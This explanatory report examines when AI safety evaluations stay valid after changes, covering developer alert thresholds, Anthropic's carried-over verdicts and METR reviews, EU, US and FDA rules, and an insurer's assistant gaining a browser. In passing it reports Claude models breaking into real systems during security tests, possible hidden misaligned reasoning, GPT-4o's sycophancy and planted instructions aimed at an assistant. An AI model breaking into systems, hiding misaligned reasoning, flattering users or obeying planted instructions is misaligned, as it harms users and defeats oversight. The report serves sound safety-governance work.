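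In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, METR disagreed with Anthropic about how much a scaffold could improve the model's performance. Anthropic had argued that the model was unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples, might make it reliable on hour-long software tasks. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because such a scaffold would be impractical and partly because serious sabotage would take far more than an hour's work. The safety margin was wide enough that the disagreement did not change the conclusion.

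### DeepMind's alert threshold

DeepMind builds a margin into its tests, which it calls early warning evaluations. Each has an *alert threshold* set below a critical capability level. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. For example, if the critical level is 50 and the alert threshold is 40, a model that scores 39 passes, and DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next round will also stay below 50.

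At least one model has passed an alert threshold. In 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the one for cyber attacks but had not reached the critical level. DeepMind thought that revisions over the next few months might reach that level, and said it had sped up its work on protections. The scheme worked as it should, because the warning came while there was still time to act.

A test result just below the alert threshold covers a model's successors only if their combined gain from training and tools is less than the gap between 40 and 50. DeepMind gives no fixed interval between tests, so outsiders can't calculate how large that gain might be. It does say that it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

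The doubling times that UK AISI measured for cyber tasks suggest that a developer testing cyber ability twice a year would need an alert threshold far below the critical level. At the rate measured with the larger token budget, the length of task that the best models can handle grows by a factor of 12 to 23 in six months. Even at the slower rates measured with a smaller budget, it grows by a factor of 4 to 7. These figures cover only one field and describe the best models from any developer.

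The assumption also requires gains to be fairly smooth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can predict the gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability, so they would say that no alert threshold can be shown to be low enough. That seems too strict for an ability that has risen steadily over many models, since the developer can plot past gains and allow for the largest one. The developer can't do this for an ability that has never been seen in any model, because there are no past gains to plot.

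A successor that scores 39 on the same test may still be more inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, so the developer has to repeat propensity tests on each new model.

### Carrying a result over to a new model

In its system cards, Anthropic has used safety assessments of earlier models to support claims about new ones. When it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, it argued that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It also argued that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, Anthropic likewise pointed out that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier.

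This argument needs both its parts. For example, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

When a developer carries a verdict over to a new model, it also carries over any mistake in the original. Within weeks of releasing Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. This weakened an argument for Opus 5's safety that relied on Fable 5's "very low" rating, even though Opus 5 itself had not changed. A developer should therefore keep a list of which verdicts depend on which, so that it can revise them together.

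### One release followed through: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, as an upgrade to Opus 5. On many evaluations it matched or exceeded Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the system card, Anthropic combines new tests with comparisons and at least one verdict from an earlier report:

| Subject | What Anthropic tested | What it compared or carried over |
|---|---|---|
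| Chemical and biological weapons | Opus 5.5 on the company's set of evaluations | Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold |
| Automated AI research | Opus 5.5, with outside testing as well | Ability at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1 |
| Cyber ability and safeguards | Opus 5.5 and its filters | The same safeguard policy as for Opus 5 |
| Work as an agent | Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards used in production | Results for earlier models |
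| Covert influence campaigns | A variant with reduced safety training | Results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Alignment tests of Opus 5.5 | The overall verdict of "low" from the August Risk Report |

The tests therefore didn't all examine the same system. The variant with reduced safety training is suitable for testing capability. The agent tests ran the model without its outer safeguards, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in them less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Customers get the model with those safeguards, so they will probably see better results than this. How much better depends on the safeguards, which the tests didn't include.

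For biological weapons, the comparison with Mythos 5.1 provides real evidence because Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 rather than assuming the two models were similar. It found only modest differences and checked whether the failings that had mattered in the earlier judgement were still present. This is a good way to reuse a judgement because it identifies the original reason and tests whether that reason still applies. It would fail if Opus 5.5 had a way around those failings that the tests didn't require.

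The misalignment verdict is harder to assess. The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 came out, and its main argument concerned Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It also claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic can extend this claim to Opus 5.5 only if the new model resembles the old ones in tendencies as well as skills. Some outside evidence is favourable, since Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in UK AISI's scenarios.

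A series of small upgrades could also add up to a large one without triggering Anthropic's rule for early updates. The company must provide a separate analysis only when a public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card counts as such an analysis, so the basis for comparison can rise with each release. Suppose that "significantly" means 5 points on the scale in the example, and that each release gains 4. Starting from 35, the fourth release reaches 51, above the danger threshold, without any release having required a separate analysis. In practice, Anthropic repeats many capability tests for each system card, which should reveal the total gain. The next Risk Report must also cover all the public models within six months. The risk is greater when the company restates a verdict without repeating the whole argument.

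### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its risk reports more than its own policy requires. The policy makes a full external review mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information an outside researcher would need. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The trust that helps govern the company can also request a review.

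*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. METR's first review covered this report and agreed that the risk was low. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might be reasoning in misaligned ways without writing this down, which the evaluations could have missed. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues.

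METR also accepted that the verdict on Opus 4 applied to Opus 4.1, but it relied on information that Anthropic had redacted from the public report. Readers could see that Anthropic had given METR details of how the models differed, but could not judge for themselves whether the difference was small enough for the verdict to carry over.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, disputes a more important point, whether the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, found it plausible that they had, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Mowshowitz reviewed the system card for the models that followed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and criticized Anthropic's treatment of the same risk more bluntly, in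 a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

In its September statement on Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that its models remain far from able to replace its researchers and engineers, and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. These are the two conditions in its policy. The second leaves a lot of room for dispute because it requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI, and how much of any speed-up AI caused. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold to make clear that it is not crossed if AI help merely keeps overall progress from slowing down. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to turn into a measurement.

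The disagreement matters even though both sides think the risk was low. An early warning threshold is supposed to trigger stronger precautions while the risk is still low, so low risk doesn't show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, and therefore whether the policy requires an outside review.

Regular reports can also correct a company's earlier verdicts. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed in the August report that filters against biological weapons had been missing for 11 months from exchanges with contractors who give feedback on the models. Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had published in February because the protections had not been running everywhere. No new model or tool was involved, so none of the triggers in the three frameworks would detect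 the problem, since they all depend on changes in the model or its use.

The terms of a review affect how far readers can rely on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

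## What regulators and government testers require after a change

Laws can require developers to retest when they would rather not, and can apply to companies that have no safety framework, such as the insurer. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on changes to AI systems, but it probably wouldn't require the insurer to retest its e-mail assistant after giving it a browser.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

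The Act places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

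Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a new assessment when an already assessed system undergoes a *substantial modification*, even if the system stays with the same user. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out the legal test. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The law then treats the system as new.

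In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its job openings, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, Schnurr thinks the answer depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

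Providers can therefore reduce later testing by planning for more changes at the start. Under *Recital 128* of the Act, changes in the performance of systems that keep learning during use don't count as substantial if the provider determined and assessed them in advance. This is reasonable if the provider tested the planned changes, but a vague plan could cover almost anything. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so most providers would judge their own plans.

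The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr expects to influence how officials read the Act, says manufacturers doing a new assessment needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The insurer can follow the same principle when it retests its assistant with a browser.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a provider may put off an improvement to avoid the requirements.

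### What the Act means for the insurer

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An assistant that answers e-mails about burst pipes is not on the list, so it has no conformity assessment that adding a browser could invalidate, even though the browser may make it much more dangerous.

If the insurer adapts the assistant to set life-insurance premiums, the system becomes high-risk and the insurer becomes its provider, with a duty to assess it. A gradual change is harder to classify. Staff might first ask the assistant to summarise medical letters and later to compare applicants, while a person still sets each premium. Schnurr describes a similar case, in which a personnel department uses a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs, and finds it unclear when such use becomes high-risk. The insurer shouldn't wait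 for a court to decide this, since it can put life-insurance work on the list of changes that void its test result.

EU insurers must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and requires them to test and approve changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. An insurer would almost certainly have to do some testing before adding a browser, but the rule doesn't specify tests for planted instructions or harmful replies.

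### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which developers sell for many different uses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes such a model can take on its provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original training used and can't estimate it, the threshold for the most advanced models is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

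The insurer would come nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the insurer fine-tuned a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each, it would use

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^6) = 3 × 10^18 operations

It would need about a million times as much training to reach the threshold.

The Commission set a high computation threshold so that people who make small modifications don't have to document a whole model. That is a sensible way to allocate paperwork, but the amount of computation used in a modification is a poor guide to whether a safety result still holds. Qi and colleagues removed a model's refusals with only ten training examples. An insurer whose modification falls below the threshold can conclude that it isn't the model's provider, but not that the earlier safety result still applies.

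The European Commission treats changes by the original developer differently. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not legally binding, but they show how it intends to enforce the Act. They consider a model to be the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run starts. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by calling an update a new model, but the updated model may have weights that no tester has examined. To address this, the guidelines require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

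### The Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives more detail. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Act's underlying duties are compulsory, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

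A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. These conditions are similar to the "void if" field in a scope statement. The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines its reasoning, such as further training, new tools, more computation per task, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the cause is a change the signatory is about to release, it must finish the new assessment first. It must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. As written, these rules cover new tools more clearly than Anthropic's own policy does.

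The Code lets a developer do less when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. The earlier model must normally have gone through the full process itself, which limits long chains of comparisons. The exception can excuse the developer from hiring outside evaluators, as the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes, and from publishing summaries of its reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

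The phrase "know of no difference" is the weak point, because a developer can truthfully say this without having looked for any. OpenAI, for example, had no release test that could have shown GPT-4o's sycophancy. A regulator should ask a developer which differences it looked for, and give little weight to a lack of findings where nobody looked.

The Code requires evaluators to bring out as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could, and to test the model as it is expected to be used. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and extra computation among the ways to bring out ability. If a developer expects customers to give its model a browser, a test without one does not meet the Code's requirement.

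The chapter covers models, not the systems that customers build from them, so testing under the Code does not include the insurer's combination of prompt, browser and memory. But the Act requires developers to give businesses that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. If the developer replaces its model, the insurer can compare the old and new documents before deciding what to retest.

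### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

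SB 53 leaves "substantial modification" undefined and requires each large developer to explain, in a published framework, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This makes the companies' triggers for retesting enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to word them vaguely, because a breach of a vague rule is hard to prove.

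New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor and the legislature agreed on amendments that bring it close to California's law, but with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents instead of California's 15 days. Incident reports matter to anyone relying on an earlier passed evaluation, because an incident can invalidate the safety claim even when nobody has changed the model.

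Both laws mainly require disclosure. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing an accurate account of weak tests, provided it did not commit to better ones in its framework. Readers then have to judge how far the tests support the release. Neither law requires the insurer to test a browser that it adds to a rented model.

### How government testers word their findings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Mukundan and colleagues describe the part on showing, before deployment, that a system is valid and reliable. NIST's accompanying playbook separates three questions: whether a test measures the property it claims to measure, whether the evidence supports the conclusion in the setting studied, and whether that conclusion carries over to the intended use. It recommends recording assumptions, consulting experts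 in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to decide in advance what to do when the support for a claim fails. Institutions could permit a narrower use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions already made. After adding the browser, the insurer could narrow its claim to the version without web access, but it would then have to test the version with web access or stop offering it.

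When the UK founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it said that the institute's evaluations would not designate any system as safe. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart (now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They called their findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have widened the findings and changed the conclusions.

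Given this wording, a developer whose model the government tested before release can fairly say so, as long as the statement includes the date and the model version. Saying that the government found the model safe goes beyond what the testers claimed.

### Plans for changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more precise way to deal with expected changes. A manufacturer that alters an authorised medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs the FDA's permission again. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, asks for three parts:

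- a description of each planned change
- a protocol that sets out the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and procedure for releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together

Suppose a program looks for skin cancer in photographs from one type of camera. The plan might allow the manufacturer to add another camera only if the program finds at least 95% of cancers in 500 new photographs from that camera. Letting patients use the program at home without a doctor would change its intended use, so the manufacturer would need to submit a new application.

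The insurer could write a similar plan for its assistant:

| Planned change | Test before release | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the system prompt | The 520 prompts, and 300 past e-mails answered by both versions | No harmful reply, and no more wrong advice about cover than before |
| Reading repair prices on three named websites | 300 copies of those sites' pages with planted instructions | The assistant follows none of the instructions |
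| Open web access, a memory or new weights | None in the plan | A new assessment |

The second row shows an advantage of writing the plan early, because engineers who have to describe a change precisely may find they need only three websites rather than the whole web. If the assistant follows none of the 300 planted instructions, the insurer can rule out failure rates above about 1%, at least for attacks like those in the test.

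The comparison with medical devices is strongest for the pass marks. The manufacturer sets them before it knows how an update performs, and the FDA reviews them, so nobody can lower the standard to let a weak update pass. The plan should also limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each one, so that a company can't keep retraining until a version passes by luck.

It holds less well for general-purpose models. The skin-cancer program has one task, and a biopsy can show whether its answer was right, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and many of its failures can't be checked against a comparable reference standard. Its developer also can't describe the next version's abilities in advance as precisely as a manufacturer can describe a new camera. The insurer knows even less about the next version of the model it rents, which is why the table requires a new assessment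 for new weights.

Even in medicine, a plan for one device may not cover its effects on others. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to alert staff if the patient gets worse afterwards. The first system's provider improves its accuracy for elderly patients, as the plan allows. The second system now receives risk scores unlike those in its tests and may miss patients it would have caught before, even though nobody has changed it. An insurer with several linked assistants would have to test the whole chain.

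### How often to require new tests

Testing everything after every change would take too much time. The insurer's original test took three testers two weeks. If its engineers change the assistant once a week, repeating the full test each time would take 312 person-weeks a year, enough work for six people, and would delay each change by at least two weeks. During the drafting of the Code, industry lobbyists similarly argued that six-monthly reports would take safety engineers away from more useful work, and that developers should update the reports only after major shifts in risk.

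Schnurr agrees that routine updates should generally stay outside the EU's rules, because a strict reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their systems. The argument is partly right, since a provider that must repeat an expensive assessment to correct a small fault may leave the fault alone. There is also reason to check it, because Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appears, and lighter rules would presumably save them money.

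Loose triggers have drawbacks too. Under one, a company could easily have classed the update that led Grok to praise Hitler as routine. Small changes can also add up to a large one, as they could under Anthropic's test of "significantly more capable". Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that this adds to the burden.

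It can also be unclear whether a test on real users counts as a release. Developers often send a random share of users to a new version and compare the results. The AI Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr warns that treating every such trial as a release would burden developers, and that a generous exemption would weaken the law. A harmful reply does a customer the same damage when it comes from a trial version, so the company should run its basic safety tests before the trial begins.

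The cost falls sharply if the kind of change determines which test is run, as in the insurer's plan. A full test once or twice a year would catch gradual drift. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, is one model for sorting the changes. Under draft guidance on the Act, an update counts as substantial if it creates new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely or more serious. The insurer's browser is clearly a substantial change by that standard.

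A rule that requires a full evaluation before any change should have an exception for urgent repairs. Without one, the rule would have delayed OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, and users would have received the model's flattering replies for longer. A regulator could let a developer make such a repair at once if the developer can reverse it, monitors the model's replies closely and completes the missing tests within a few days.
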